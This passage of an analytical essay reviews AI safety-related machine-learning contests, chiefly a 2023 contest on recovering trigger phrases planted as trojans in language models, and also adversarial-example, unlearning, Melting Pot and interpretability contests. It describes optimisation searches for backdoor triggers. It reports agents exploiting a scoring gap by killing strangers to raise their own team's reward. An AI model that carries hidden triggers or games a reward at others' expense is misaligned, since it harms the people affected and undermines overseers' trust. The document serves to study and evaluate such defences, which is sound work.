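Suri's leaderboard scores, out of 100, followed the same pattern. His first method scored less than 2. Adapting the public GCG code raised his score to about 20, and starting each search from a known trigger for another target raised it to about 30. Running more searches and reusing each successful trigger as a starting point brought it to 56. By then his guesses produced the targets nearly every time. He then tried to match the planted triggers more closely, which raised recall from about 13 to 16 but slightly reduced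 elicitation, so his total hardly changed. He finished ninth of 26 with the smaller model and seventh of 16 with the larger one.

Starting a search from a known trigger is also a narrow fix, because a defender who has no known triggers can't do it. Confirm Labs discovered the trick too, and found that a search starting from a trigger for an unrelated target sometimes needed only one to three steps. The team was surprised and thought the training might have linked the trojans inside the model, which could be worth studying.

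### Why better searches missed the planted triggers

Confirm Labs could produce every target on demand but didn't come across the planted triggers. It found out why by starting its search at the planted triggers themselves. If a planted trigger worked better than all the similar phrases around it, the search would stay there. With the smaller model, it stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers in the development phase and about 33% in the test phase.

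In most cases, a slightly different phrase made the target more likely than the planted trigger did. So a search for the most effective phrase will usually move away from the planted trigger, even after landing on it. Confirm Labs tried several changes to make the search favour planted triggers, but none worked.

The rise from 5.5% to 33% shows that how the organisers built the models mattered. Maloyan and colleagues say the organisers tried to fix this problem for the test phase. If they could have made every planted trigger work better than its neighbours, success at elicitation might have been better evidence of which triggers they had planted.

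The task may also have been impossible. Maloyan and colleagues speculate that the theorists' result about undetectable trojans in simple cases might extend to modern language models. Confirm Labs is more hopeful about this contest, where entrants had the original model for comparison, and suggests that tools for studying a network's internal workings might help. The team tried to work out what the organisers had changed inside the model, but failed because the organisers had also trained it to resist standard searches.

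As in 2022, this extra training also put the supplied baselines at a disadvantage, which made a large margin over them easier to get.

### What a random baseline would have told entrants

According to CodaLab, the leaderboard was partly meant for comparing entries with the supplied baselines. An entrant who saw UAT's recall of 0.131 there could reasonably have assumed that the method had recovered something. A row for random sentences would have shown that it had recovered nothing and that a recall of 0.16 wasn't much of an achievement.

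The row would also have helped in judging the final score. Random sentences score about 7 points out of 100 even if they never produce a target, and the three supplied baselines scored about 8. Suri's first method scored less than 2, worse than copying out plausible sentences would have. He soon abandoned it anyway, but a visible score of 7 would have made it obvious how bad the method was.

Entrants could have estimated the random baseline themselves. They had 200 known triggers for 20 targets, so they could have treated one target's triggers as guesses for another and computed the recall. At least two teams did learn roughly what random guesses would score, although it's unclear from their accounts when. The organisers could have done the same calculation once for everybody.

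The organisers had already dealt with a similar problem in the other track. In July 2023, *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) announced a new scoring formula for that track "so that random inputs receive low scores". The only change it listed for the trojan track was to measure elicitation by BLEU, which gives credit for partly correct outputs, instead of by exact matches. It does not indicate whether the organisers had tested random guesses on recall.

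Publishing the random score might not have changed the winning methods, because elicitation was still worth half the final score and teams knew how to improve it. The main benefit would have been a more accurate picture of the results. Knowing early that recall was at chance might also have led the organisers to revise the measure before the test phase.

### How far the metric was at fault

The missing baseline hid the failure, but the metric had more effect on what earned points. A team could get almost half the maximum score without learning anything about the triggers the organisers had planted.

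The metric did give teams a reason to look for the planted triggers, though. A team that recovered all of them would have added about 0.43 to its final score. With average luck, a team that found just one of the ten triggers for each target would have had a recall of (1 + 9 × 0.14) / 10, or about 0.23. That would have added 0.043 to its final score, more than three times what the best entry gained over random sentences. Once several teams could produce nearly every target, they could gain many more points only by improving recall, and both Confirm Labs and Suri worked on it. The strongest teams tried the stated task and failed, so it would be unfair to say that the ranking drew them away from it.

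However, the scoring was a poor guide for anyone making slow progress. A method that found 8 of the 800 planted triggers exactly would have raised recall by less than 0.01, smaller than the disagreement over what random sentences score. A count of exact matches would have risen from 0 to 8, and every team would have known the method was worth studying.

The order of the top teams also depended on details unrelated to trojans. Confirm Labs measured its own elicitation score as 100%, but the official scores were 97% and 98% because of small numerical differences in how the computers ran the model. This lowered the team's final score by 1 to 1.5 points out of 100. By comparison, the best entry's advantage over random sentences on recall added only about 1.4 points. Maloyan and colleagues describe removing triggers that failed for this numerical reason before submission, along with guesses that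 were too similar to each other. A varied set of guesses has more chances of an accidental match, so the second filter could raise recall without finding any of the inserted triggers.

Combining the measures differently would have helped only a little. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest on defending models against backdoors (trojans), uses a geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two measures, so an entry that scores zero on either one gets zero overall. Under this formula, the best 2023 entry would have scored 0.41 instead of 0.58, and random sentences that never produced a target would have scored 0. But the rise in elicitation, with recall held at the random level, would still have added about eight times as much to the score as the rise in recall that followed.

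Subtracting the score expected by chance would have been more informative. If random sentences count as 0 and perfect recovery as 1, the best entry's recall becomes (0.167 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 0.03, and all three supplied baselines fall below zero. The organisers could have reported elicitation beside this number as a separate result. A quick way to find inputs that cause harmful outputs is useful because it lets developers test a model before release, but it doesn't reveal what someone has hidden in the model.

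### What tuning did for a known method

GCG appears twice in the table, with an elicitation score of 0.068 in one row and 0.987 in the other. The difference is too large to come from tuning alone. The footnotes identify the weaker version only as the public code, while the best entries also started from known triggers and filtered their results. Maloyan and colleagues attributed the stronger version to the winning team in 2024, but Maloyan called it the "best run" in 2026.

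Suri's result suggests that the lower score understates what the public code could do. He made only simple changes to the code and reached a total score of about 20 out of 100. If his recall was already about 13, his elicitation score must have been about 27, four times the weaker version's score in the table. He may have tested on the easier development models, which could explain part of the difference.

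The effect of tuning is easier to measure in Confirm Labs' work. By adjusting GCG's settings, the team cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single high-end graphics card. It also improved the search by focusing it on the target words the model was least likely to produce, since one wrong word can lead the model away from the rest of the target.

Speed mattered because the contest limited teams to two days on one of these cards for the smaller model. A full entry needed 1,600 guesses, 20 for each of 80 targets. These would take about 53 hours at 120 seconds each, which is over the limit, but less than eight hours at 17 seconds each, leaving time for harder targets or better guesses. An entrant who ran GCG with its default settings could easily have concluded that the method was too slow for the task.

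Straznickas and colleagues say that papers proposing new attacks on language models often compared them with a badly tuned GCG, counted computation unfairly or chose baselines that were too easy to beat. In one comparison they criticise, the two methods took about the same time, but GCG ran on a single graphics card while the other method also made many calls to GPT-4. The members of Confirm Labs had won with GCG, so they had some reason to defend it, and they cite only a few papers. But they had shown that GCG's default settings were far from the best, which casts doubt on any comparison that used those settings.

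### Trigger recovery since 2023

The next year's contest used the same two measures. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* (2024) describes a track in which entrants recovered triggers from a language model that writes code. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, then included this track among seven research contests that they used to test AI agents. Each agent received a starter kit with a simple baseline, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry it closed:

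gap closed = (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline) × 100%

On trigger recovery, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed 39.9% of the gap. Agents based on four other models closed between 6% and 13%. Each figure is the best of eight attempts. The models are now about two years old, so current agents would probably do much better. When the researchers gave the GPT-4o agent ideas from human experts, its result fell slightly, from 10.4% to 8.8%.

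This measure has the same weakness as the 2023 ranking if the human entries also led because of elicitation. With the 2023 figures, an agent that started from PEZ could close 40% of the gap by raising its elicitation score from 0.05 to 0.45, without recovering any planted triggers. Zhang and colleagues chose contests that they thought required new methods, but a higher combined score doesn't show which half of the task an agent improved.

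Maloyan hypothesizes that the gap between elicitation and recall will grow as models get larger, because a larger network has more ways to store a trigger. His experiments used the smaller of the two 2023 models, and nobody did well on recall with the larger one either, so the contest provides little evidence for or against this.

Others doubt that this kind of trojan is the right one to study. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, which describes an evaluation of trigger-recovery techniques on a few hundred models its authors trained for the purpose, argues that researchers usually plant trojans with a little extra training, and that a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach the public. It also objects to the usual assumption that one specific phrase sets off one specific behaviour, since newer models are increasingly aware of their situation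 and could respond to much subtler signals. The 2023 contest rested on this assumption, so even a team that recovered all 800 triggers might have had little success against a more sophisticated attacker.

More recent results on fixed triggers are much better than those from 2023. Wizwand's *Backdoor Detection on sleeper agents Task 1*, a leaderboard for models with hidden behaviour, lists a scanner from February 2026 tested on seven language models. The triggers it recovered were 85% to 100% similar to the real ones on six of the models and 65% similar on the seventh. The leaderboard has no entry for any other method or for random guesses, repeating the omission of 2023. Chance is very unlikely to explain similarities close to 100%, but it could account for some of the 65%.

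## Did winners of other safety-related contests advance the stated goals?

Most winners advanced the stated goals only in part. Organisers have published detailed reports on five other safety-related contests, held between 2017 and 2024, and the best entries beat the baselines in all five. But in three of them, the winner did worse than some lower-ranked entries on a measure closer to the stated goal. The clearest success was a small contest on interpretability, where the score came closest to measuring what the organisers wanted.

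### Defences against adversarial examples, 2017

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran at NeurIPS 2017 to speed up research on these examples and on classifiers that resist them. The paper treats this as AI safety because somebody could one day use similar weaknesses to take control of far more powerful systems.

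A researcher who proposes a defence can only test it against attacks they already know, and someone else's new attack may break it. The organisers therefore had independent teams write 156 attacks and 107 defences, and ran them against one another on 5,000 secret images. The attackers had no access to the defences they would face.

A defence's score was the share of altered images it classified correctly, averaged over all the attacks. After the contest, the organisers also calculated a worst-case score, which was the defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

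| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best supplied baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The best supplied baseline was a network trained on adversarial examples made with several other networks. It finished in the middle of the field, so it was a reasonable method by the contest's own measure, but it misclassified almost every image under the attack that worked best against it.

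TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won by cleaning each image before classifying it. A denoising network predicted the noise that an attacker had added, and the program subtracted this noise from the image. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. TSAIL trained its denoiser to reduce a different error:

L = Σ |f(x̂) − f(x)|

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned one, and f is the response of a late layer in the classifier. The denoiser could leave some noise as long as the classifier responded as it would to the original.

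According to the team's own paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), TSAIL trained on 14 kinds of attack. It put a denoiser in front of each of four existing networks and averaged their outputs. One of the four appears to be the same network as the best supplied baseline, in which case the winner partly extended it.

Rafael Moraes came 24th but would have come first if entries had been ranked by their worst-case results. This matters for the stated goal because a real attacker has no reason to pick an average attack. However, TSAIL knew how the organisers would rank the entries, so it had no incentive to protect its weakest point. It might have done better in the worst case if the contest had rewarded that.

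Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, later tested the defence that TSAIL published. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the denoiser. With an unmodified existing attack, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, the smallest of the four limits in the contest. They could also make the classifier give any wrong answer they chose.

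This was a much harder test than the one TSAIL had entered. Kurakin and colleagues had already noted that defences based on cleaning images fail when the attacker knows about them, but they took TSAIL's win as evidence that such a defence can still work when the attacker doesn't. Athalye and Carlini reply that, in their experience, defences that fail against a fully informed attacker tend to fail against a less informed one too. The contest's figures support them, since one attack reduced TSAIL's accuracy to 12% without access to its defence.

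So the contest helped the testing of defences more than the defences themselves. It showed that independent attackers find weaknesses that are not visible in average accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues concluded roughly the same, writing that high average accuracy seemed achievable but that anyone who found the right examples could still fool a model.

### Machine unlearning, 2023

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A company might need this if users ask it to delete their data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) reports on the first NeurIPS contest on the subject. The organisers wanted to draw attention to the problem and encourage better algorithms. They also wanted to start a discussion about how to evaluate those algorithms rigorously.

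Entrants received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. They had to write an algorithm that made the model forget some of those people while staying accurate on everyone else. The contest ran on Kaggle for under three months and attracted 1,121 teams, many more than any other contest here.

A company can make a model forget data perfectly by retraining it without that data, but this is slow, so the organisers limited each algorithm to roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes. They then measured how closely its results resembled those of retraining. Because training involves some randomness, comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model would show very little, so the organisers compared 512 of each.

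For every deleted photograph, the scoring program looked at how confident each model was in the correct answer. It then searched for the rule that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If even the best rule makes many mistakes, the algorithm has forgotten the photograph well. The program turned the rates of the two possible mistakes, FPR (false positives) and FNR (false negatives), into a single number:

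ε = max( log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] )

δ is a small constant. If it is close to zero and the best rule is no better than a coin toss, both error rates are 50% and ε is 0. If the rule is wrong only 10% of the time in each direction, ε is log 9, or about 2.2. The algorithm earned points for each photograph, and the points halved with every further 0.5 of ε, so this second photograph would earn a sixteenth as much as the first.

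Averaging these points over all the deleted photographs gives a forgetting score F. The final score also took account of any damage to the model:

final score = F × (accuracy on retained data / same for retraining) × (accuracy on test data / same for retraining)

The baseline in the organisers' report is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the retained data and relies on this to make it forget the rest. This hardly worked, because the fine-tuned model still classified 93.6% of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model retrained without them. It also had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods tested.

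Most of the top entries first erased information and then repaired the damage. To erase information, some teams reset part of the network and others added random noise to its weights. The winner, fanchuan, pushed the model's predictions for deleted photographs towards equal probabilities for every answer, then made its outputs for deleted and retained photographs less alike. To repair the model, most teams trained it on the retained data again, so the second half of a typical entry was roughly the same as the baseline. We can't tell whether they took this step from the baseline, because it is an obvious way to restore a damaged model.

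Triantafillou and colleagues retested seven of the top eight entries against established methods, using a more careful version of the evaluation. Several entries beat all the established methods in both forgetting and the final score. The organisers call this substantial progress but note that entrants had spent weeks improving their results on this metric, while other researchers may have designed the established methods for different purposes. Some of the lead could therefore come from tuning to the metric.

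To see how easily others could reuse the methods, the organisers tried them on a dataset of handwritten characters. They made it similar in size and structure to the original dataset so that the teams' settings would have a good chance of working. They tested each method with its settings unchanged, and again after trying three values for each of three settings.

Some of the top entries still beat the established methods, but Random Label, an older method that teaches the model arbitrary answers for the deleted data, outperformed several others after light tuning. With unchanged settings, Sebastian Oleszko's fourth-placed method was by far the best. It prunes 99% of the network's weights before repairing it. In the original task, it had the best forgetting score but was penalised most for reduced accuracy. The organisers caution that thorough tuning on the new data could change this order.

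On the second goal, the contest produced a more rigorous measure than researchers had commonly used. Many papers only compare the model's accuracy on the deleted data with that of a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar results on this test could have very different forgetting scores. The ranking of the top methods stayed the same under most versions of the new evaluation, but changed under the version that needs the least compute. That version starts every run from a single original model, and it underestimated fanchuan's forgetting score. The organisers had used it in the contest to save compute.

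The amount of computation required also limits how useful the measure is outside a contest. Someone who has to train hundreds of models to check an unlearning algorithm would do better to retrain one model without the data. The organisers answer that one such evaluation could cover many later uses, but only if the algorithm behaves predictably on new data. The mixed results on handwritten characters show that this isn't yet safe to assume.

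*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, appeared within a year of the contest and cites six of the top teams' solutions. These citations are evidence that other researchers noticed the entries, which was one of the organisers' aims, but not that anyone has used the methods to delete real people's data.

### Cooperation with strangers in Melting Pot, 2023

The Melting Pot contest is the clearest case of a winner going against the organisers' intentions. NeurIPS listed it as a contest for agents that cooperate and can "generalize to new situations beyond training". AIcrowd, the host, told entrants they would need "true cooperative intelligence" to succeed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* says the organisers also hoped to build agreement on how to measure cooperation.

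Trivedi, Khan and colleagues' retrospective, *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. They wanted to advance this ability rather than just general skill, because a generally skilled agent could also be better at coercing others.

The contest used four simple video games in which players have some shared and some conflicting interests. In one of them, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, but nobody can pick apples while cleaning. Each team supplied a group of agents, and the organisers mixed these with their own agents, which the team's agents had never played with. The team's agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final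 ranking used 51 hidden ones.

The score was the average reward of the team's own agents. The strangers' rewards didn't count, even though the definition of cooperative intelligence includes social welfare, which the organisers measured as the total reward of everyone in the game. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could benefit both itself and others, but this didn't rule out doing well at the others' expense.

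Trivedi and colleagues saw on video two agents from one team work together to kill the only stranger and then share the territory. This behavior can raise a team's score without raising the total. In a hypothetical case, two teammates and a stranger share some territory and earn 10 points each. If the teammates kill the stranger and split the territory, they earn 15 points each, so the team's score rises by half while the total stays at 30.

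Most submissions built on the supplied baseline, a set of agents that each learned independently by reinforcement learning. The starter kit shrank the game's images from 88 pixels across to 11 so that people without powerful computers could train agents quickly, and the organisers credit this with increasing participation.

The organisers set a higher standard on the leaderboard than the supplied code reached, scaling the scores so that 1.0 matched the best result from their earlier published methods. Only eight of the 73 teams that submitted agents in the first phase scored above 1.0, as did eight of the 23 teams in the final. The supplied code evidently made it easy to enter, but most teams couldn't improve on it enough to match the best known methods.

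The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the team's agents began Clean Up by lining up along the west wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest picked apples. In a game about claiming territory, the agents opened with a fixed sequence of moves to recognise one another. They treated players who didn't perform it as strangers, and attacked those they could reach.

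These rules succeeded for much the same reason as the scripts in the Minecraft contests. The games were fixed and easy for a person to understand, so the team could watch its agents, find a weakness and write a rule to correct it. The organisers think trained agents would have had an advantage in more complicated games.

Other teams had also worked out that the score rewarded favouritism. In the appendix, MeltingTeam, a top-six team that built on the supplied code, describes its approach to the game based on the prisoner's dilemma. It believed the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and betray strangers. It couldn't find a way for a trained agent to use the images to tell the two apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody. The difficulty of learning this distinction seems to have led to better behaviour than the strategy the team considered ideal.

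Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the strangers with low rewards, and that the problem was worst among the hand-written entries. They had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between the two groups, and say they hadn't considered hand-written ones. The top two teams also did very well in a few games and badly in others. The hidden scenarios were more like the public ones than the organisers expected, which made the hidden ones easier to tune for. The organisers suggest that future contests should rank teams game by game, use more than one measure of welfare and include more varied hidden scenarios.

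In a later analysis, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate skill at cooperation from skill in general. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required, such as following conventions or returning favours. For each entry and each kind of cooperation j, Tešić and colleagues modelled the chance of success in scenario i as

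λ = (1 − d)ρ + dθ

where d is 1 if the scenario requires that kind of cooperation and 0 if it doesn't. θ is the entry's ability at that kind of cooperation, and ρ is its chance of success when it isn't required. They multiplied these values across all the kinds of cooperation to predict the entry's score in the scenario.

The high-scoring entries had clearly higher values of ρ, so they did especially well where cooperation wasn't needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. Tešić and colleagues think some leading teams may have focused on situations where cooperation brought little benefit. The evidence for this is only moderate, because a high ρ could also mean that an agent is generally competent. Many of the labels also applied to only a few scenarios, and the analysis used just seven of the original 16. Some of the people who did the analysis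 had also worked on the contest report, so it isn't an independent check.

The contest advanced one of its aims, though not in the way the organisers had hoped. It showed that an agent's own reward is a poor measure of cooperation, but it didn't produce agreement on how to measure it.

### Concordia, 2024

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest the following year. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* gives the contest's goal as advancing research on cooperation between agents based on language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* gives the primary goal as building a community of researchers working on this, and the secondary goal as designing cooperative agents. Which goal ranks first affects how to judge the contest, because a contest can build a community even if its winning agents are disappointing.

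The agents took part in stories told in text. In one, friends who preferred different pubs had to agree on where to go, and in another, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Fixed rules like those of Marlshmallows would be hard to write for open conversation. The organisers required every team to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win just by paying for a better one. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations and choose what text to give the model before the agent acted.

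Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline, and most of the others were about as good as it or significantly worse.

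The entrants' ideas are hard to judge from these results. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to the language model, which sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. Code written around a small model from 2024 may have been unable to correct these errors, and the same designs might perform quite differently with a current model.

Several entrants also reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones. The organisers see this as a possible sign that teams had overfitted their agents to the public scenarios. Melting Pot had a similar problem, but its winner still came first on the hidden scenarios.

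The top three Concordia agents also remained the top three under several methods of combining the results. Persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline. This fits the goal if an agent persuades others to accept a deal that benefits everyone, but persuasion can also get an agent a better deal at someone else's expense. The Melting Pot organisers had worried about this kind of mixed-use skill. The contest seems to have made progress on its primary goal, given the number of participants, while its best agents made only modest progress on the second.

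### Interpretability tools, 2024

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted an interpretability contest in 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) explain in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that better tools could help people oversee AI systems, but that progress is hard to judge because it is hard to measure how well someone understands a network. They therefore planted trojans in an image classifier and tested whether a tool helped people identify the triggers.

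The contest built on an earlier benchmark that had compared nine existing tools on 12 trojans. The triggers were patches pasted onto an image (such as a smiley face), styles applied to the whole image (such as a jelly bean texture), or ordinary objects (such as a fork). For each trojan, each tool produced ten pictures or captions, and 100 people used them to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best of the nine tools, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The organisers reported the guessing rate next to the results, which the organisers of the 2023 trojan contest did not do.

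The first challenge was to beat 49% with a new method. Jieun Yun and five colleagues did so by modifying one of the nine tools. That tool trains an image generator to produce patches that make the network give the answer the attacker chose. Their version also compared the trojaned network with a clean one and used the differences to select the most informative patches.

The second challenge was to name the triggers of four more trojans, which the organisers had kept secret. For one trojan, a spoon in the picture could make the network answer "lawn mower". Entrants could use any method.

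| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Nicolson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Nguyen | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |

Nguyen used a tool that Casper and others had published in 2022 and found one trigger. The other four entrants, who had developed or modified methods for the contest, found three or four each. The secret trojans were fairly unreliable. The chair trigger worked only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entrants named it.

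This second challenge makes the results more convincing because nobody could tune a method to triggers they didn't know. Teams had to find the actual trigger and couldn't succeed with another input that had the same effect, as teams had in the 2023 trojan contest. The record-breaking entry did well at both challenges, which suggests that its improvement wasn't specific to the 12 known trojans.

However, both entries that named all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. Angus Nicolson's method measures how sensitive each network is to a long list of words, then picks out the words to which the trojaned network is more sensitive than the clean one. Anyone can download a suitable clean network for a standard image task, but the comparison would be harder for a model with no close public equivalent. Nicolson points out that an expert could instead use the method interactively to test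 their own guesses.

Triggers based on a style remained difficult for every tool. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that not all faults in real networks are likely to resemble trojans, and they describe testing tools on trojans as a basic sanity check. The contest drew only five entries, all from people willing to take on a specialised task, so it is weak evidence of what a larger field would have tried. It did produce new tools that helped people do what the organisers wanted, and none of the other four contests achieved this so directly.

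### The five contests compared

| Contest | Stated goal | Baseline and score | Winner and score | Use of the baseline | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, 2017 | Classifiers that resist attack | Specially trained network, 77.3% | Denoiser, 95.3% | Winner apparently reused the network | Better on average, but 11.8% in the worst case |
| Unlearning, 2023 | Better algorithms and evaluation | Fine-tuning, lowest forgetting score | Erasing, then repairing | Most top entries included a similar step | Better evaluation, mixed results on new data |
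| Melting Pot, 2023 | Agents that cooperate with strangers | Best earlier method, 1.0 | Hand-written rules, above 1.0 | Most entries used the supplied learning code, but the winner wrote rules | Winner favoured its own group |
| Concordia, 2024 | A research community, then cooperative agents | "Rational agent" | Five agents clearly above it | Unclear | Many participants, modest gains |
| Interpretability, 2024 | Tools that help people find trojans | Best of nine tools, 49% | Modified tool, above 49% | Winner modified one of the nine | Direct progress, except on styles |

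Most often, a lower-ranked entry came closer to the stated goal than the winner did. In the 2017 contest, the 24th-place entry had the best worst-case accuracy. In the unlearning contest, the fourth-place method was the easiest to reuse on new data, and in Melting Pot, trained agents generally treated strangers better than the winner's hand-written ones. Concordia's results don't clearly fit this pattern, and the interpretability contest goes against it.

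The scoring rules explain this pattern better than the baselines do. The winners in 2017 and in the interpretability contest both seem to have extended an existing method, but only the 2017 winner proved fragile. The Melting Pot winner ignored the supplied agents and did the most to undermine the goal. But the scoring rules had gaps in both 2017 and Melting Pot. The 2017 organisers averaged over attacks, although a real attacker would choose the best one, and the Melting Pot organisers left out the strangers' rewards. A stronger baseline would have raised the score needed to win either contest without giving anyone a reason to address these gaps.

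## Does a strong baseline widen or narrow what entrants try?

A strong baseline might free entrants to work on the hard part of a task, because the organisers have already dealt with the rest, or it might lock them into extending the baseline. In the contests with the fullest records, both seem to happen, and the outcome seems to depend largely on how much of the task the baseline already solves.

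In four of these contests, the organisers supplied methods of very different strength. Entrants planned delivery routes, trained agents to find diamonds in Minecraft, played the dungeon game NetHack, or looked for trojans in models of spacecraft data. The routing, NetHack and diamond contests were not about safety. The first two are useful only as comparisons, but the diamond contest was a sister competition of BASALT.

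### A leading solver for half of a contest

In the EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 contest, entrants wrote programs that planned delivery routes to reach each customer within a set time window with as little driving as possible. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers from machine learning and operations research, the mathematical study of planning. *The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the problem. In the static version, the program knew all the orders from the start. In the dynamic version, new orders arrived every hour, and the program had to decide which to send out immediately and which to hold so that it could combine them with later ones.

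For the static version, the organisers supplied Hybrid Genetic Search. This method keeps a pool of solutions, combines pairs of them, and improves the results with small changes, such as moving a customer to another route. Kool and others had won part of an earlier contest with the same code. ORTEC (2022), the routing-software company that sponsored this contest, said it supplied a state-of-the-art solver to encourage real improvements on it.

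The baselines for the dynamic version were much weaker. The best of the simple ones, called greedy, sent out every order immediately. The organisers later added two neural networks to choose which orders to send, but neither beat greedy. *Hybrid Genetic Search for Dynamic Vehicle Routing with Time Windows* (Ghannam and Gleixner, 2023) reports that one of the networks had effectively learned to be greedy. All these baselines used Hybrid Genetic Search to plan the routes.

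The same teams therefore had a strong baseline for one problem and weak baselines for another during the same months. The figures below are average driving times in seconds, from the public leaderboard on ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition*.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 180,867 | 391,197 |
| Best entry | 180,563 | 333,491 |
| Reduction | 0.17% | 14.8% |

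All ten finalists kept Hybrid Genetic Search to build routes, but none used a supplied rule for choosing orders without changing it. On the static problem, they mostly tuned the solver or replaced some of its parts. OptiML, which came first on that problem, removed several components.

Entrants tried many more ideas on the dynamic problem. Three teams trained neural networks, two simulated possible future orders, and two looked for orders close to urgent ones. Another team calculated how much it might regret sending an order too early. The other two changed the objective so that a solver could leave some orders for later.

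The winning team, Kleopatra, combined a neural network with the supplied solver. Baty, Jungel and colleagues (2023), in *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*, explain that the network gives each order a prize θ, and a modified Hybrid Genetic Search then chooses the orders and routes that maximise

Σ θ − Σ c

The first sum covers the orders the solver serves, and the second covers the driving cost c of each leg. If an order has a prize of 10 and adds 6 to the driving cost, the solver serves it now. If it adds 14, the order waits unless it is urgent. The team trained the network to imitate a planner that could see all the day's future orders. Baty and colleagues prove that some set of prizes always leads to the best decision, so the hard part is learning to predict them.

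One of the supplied networks had imitated the same kind of planner, but its cost was 7% higher than the greedy method's. An entrant could easily have concluded that imitation didn't work for this problem. Kleopatra found a better way to imitate the planner, but we can't tell whether the poor baseline discouraged other teams from trying imitation.

The results on the dynamic problem fit the idea that a strong baseline frees entrants, since the finalists could leave the routes to the solver and concentrate on choosing orders. The static results look as if the baseline locked entrants in, but the task explains them at least as well. Many of the static problems were so small that the supplied solver always found an optimal or nearly optimal answer quickly, according to Kool and colleagues, so a completely new method couldn't have done much better on them.

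The ranking rule also encouraged tuning, because it averaged each team's rank on the two problems. In the final, OptiML beat Team SB to second place. OptiML's cost on the static problem was 0.016% lower, which put it two ranks higher there, while Team SB's cost on the dynamic problem was 0.3% lower. Team SB would have come second if the organisers had averaged the costs instead.

Further down the leaderboard, more entrants stayed close to the weak baselines. Of the 49 teams listed, 14 had a dynamic cost within 1% of the greedy baseline's. Two of these had exactly the same scores as one of the supplied networks on both problems, so they probably submitted it unchanged. Some of the 14 may have cared only about the static problem or just wanted to test the submission system.

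OptiML later released its trimmed and tuned solver as PyVRP, and *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing* (2026) uses it as a comparison method. Extending a strong baseline can therefore be useful even when the gain in the contest is tiny.

### Diamonds with and without scripts

To obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to complete 11 earlier steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. Agents in the MineRL Diamond contests earned points for each step, from 1 for the first log to 1,024 for the diamond, for a maximum total of 1,571. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the main goal as using human demonstrations to help agents learn from less experience. The organisers limited training to eight million frames of play and retrained the final entries themselves.

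| Edition and track | Supplied methods | Hand-written behaviour | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Five learned | Restricted | 61.61 |
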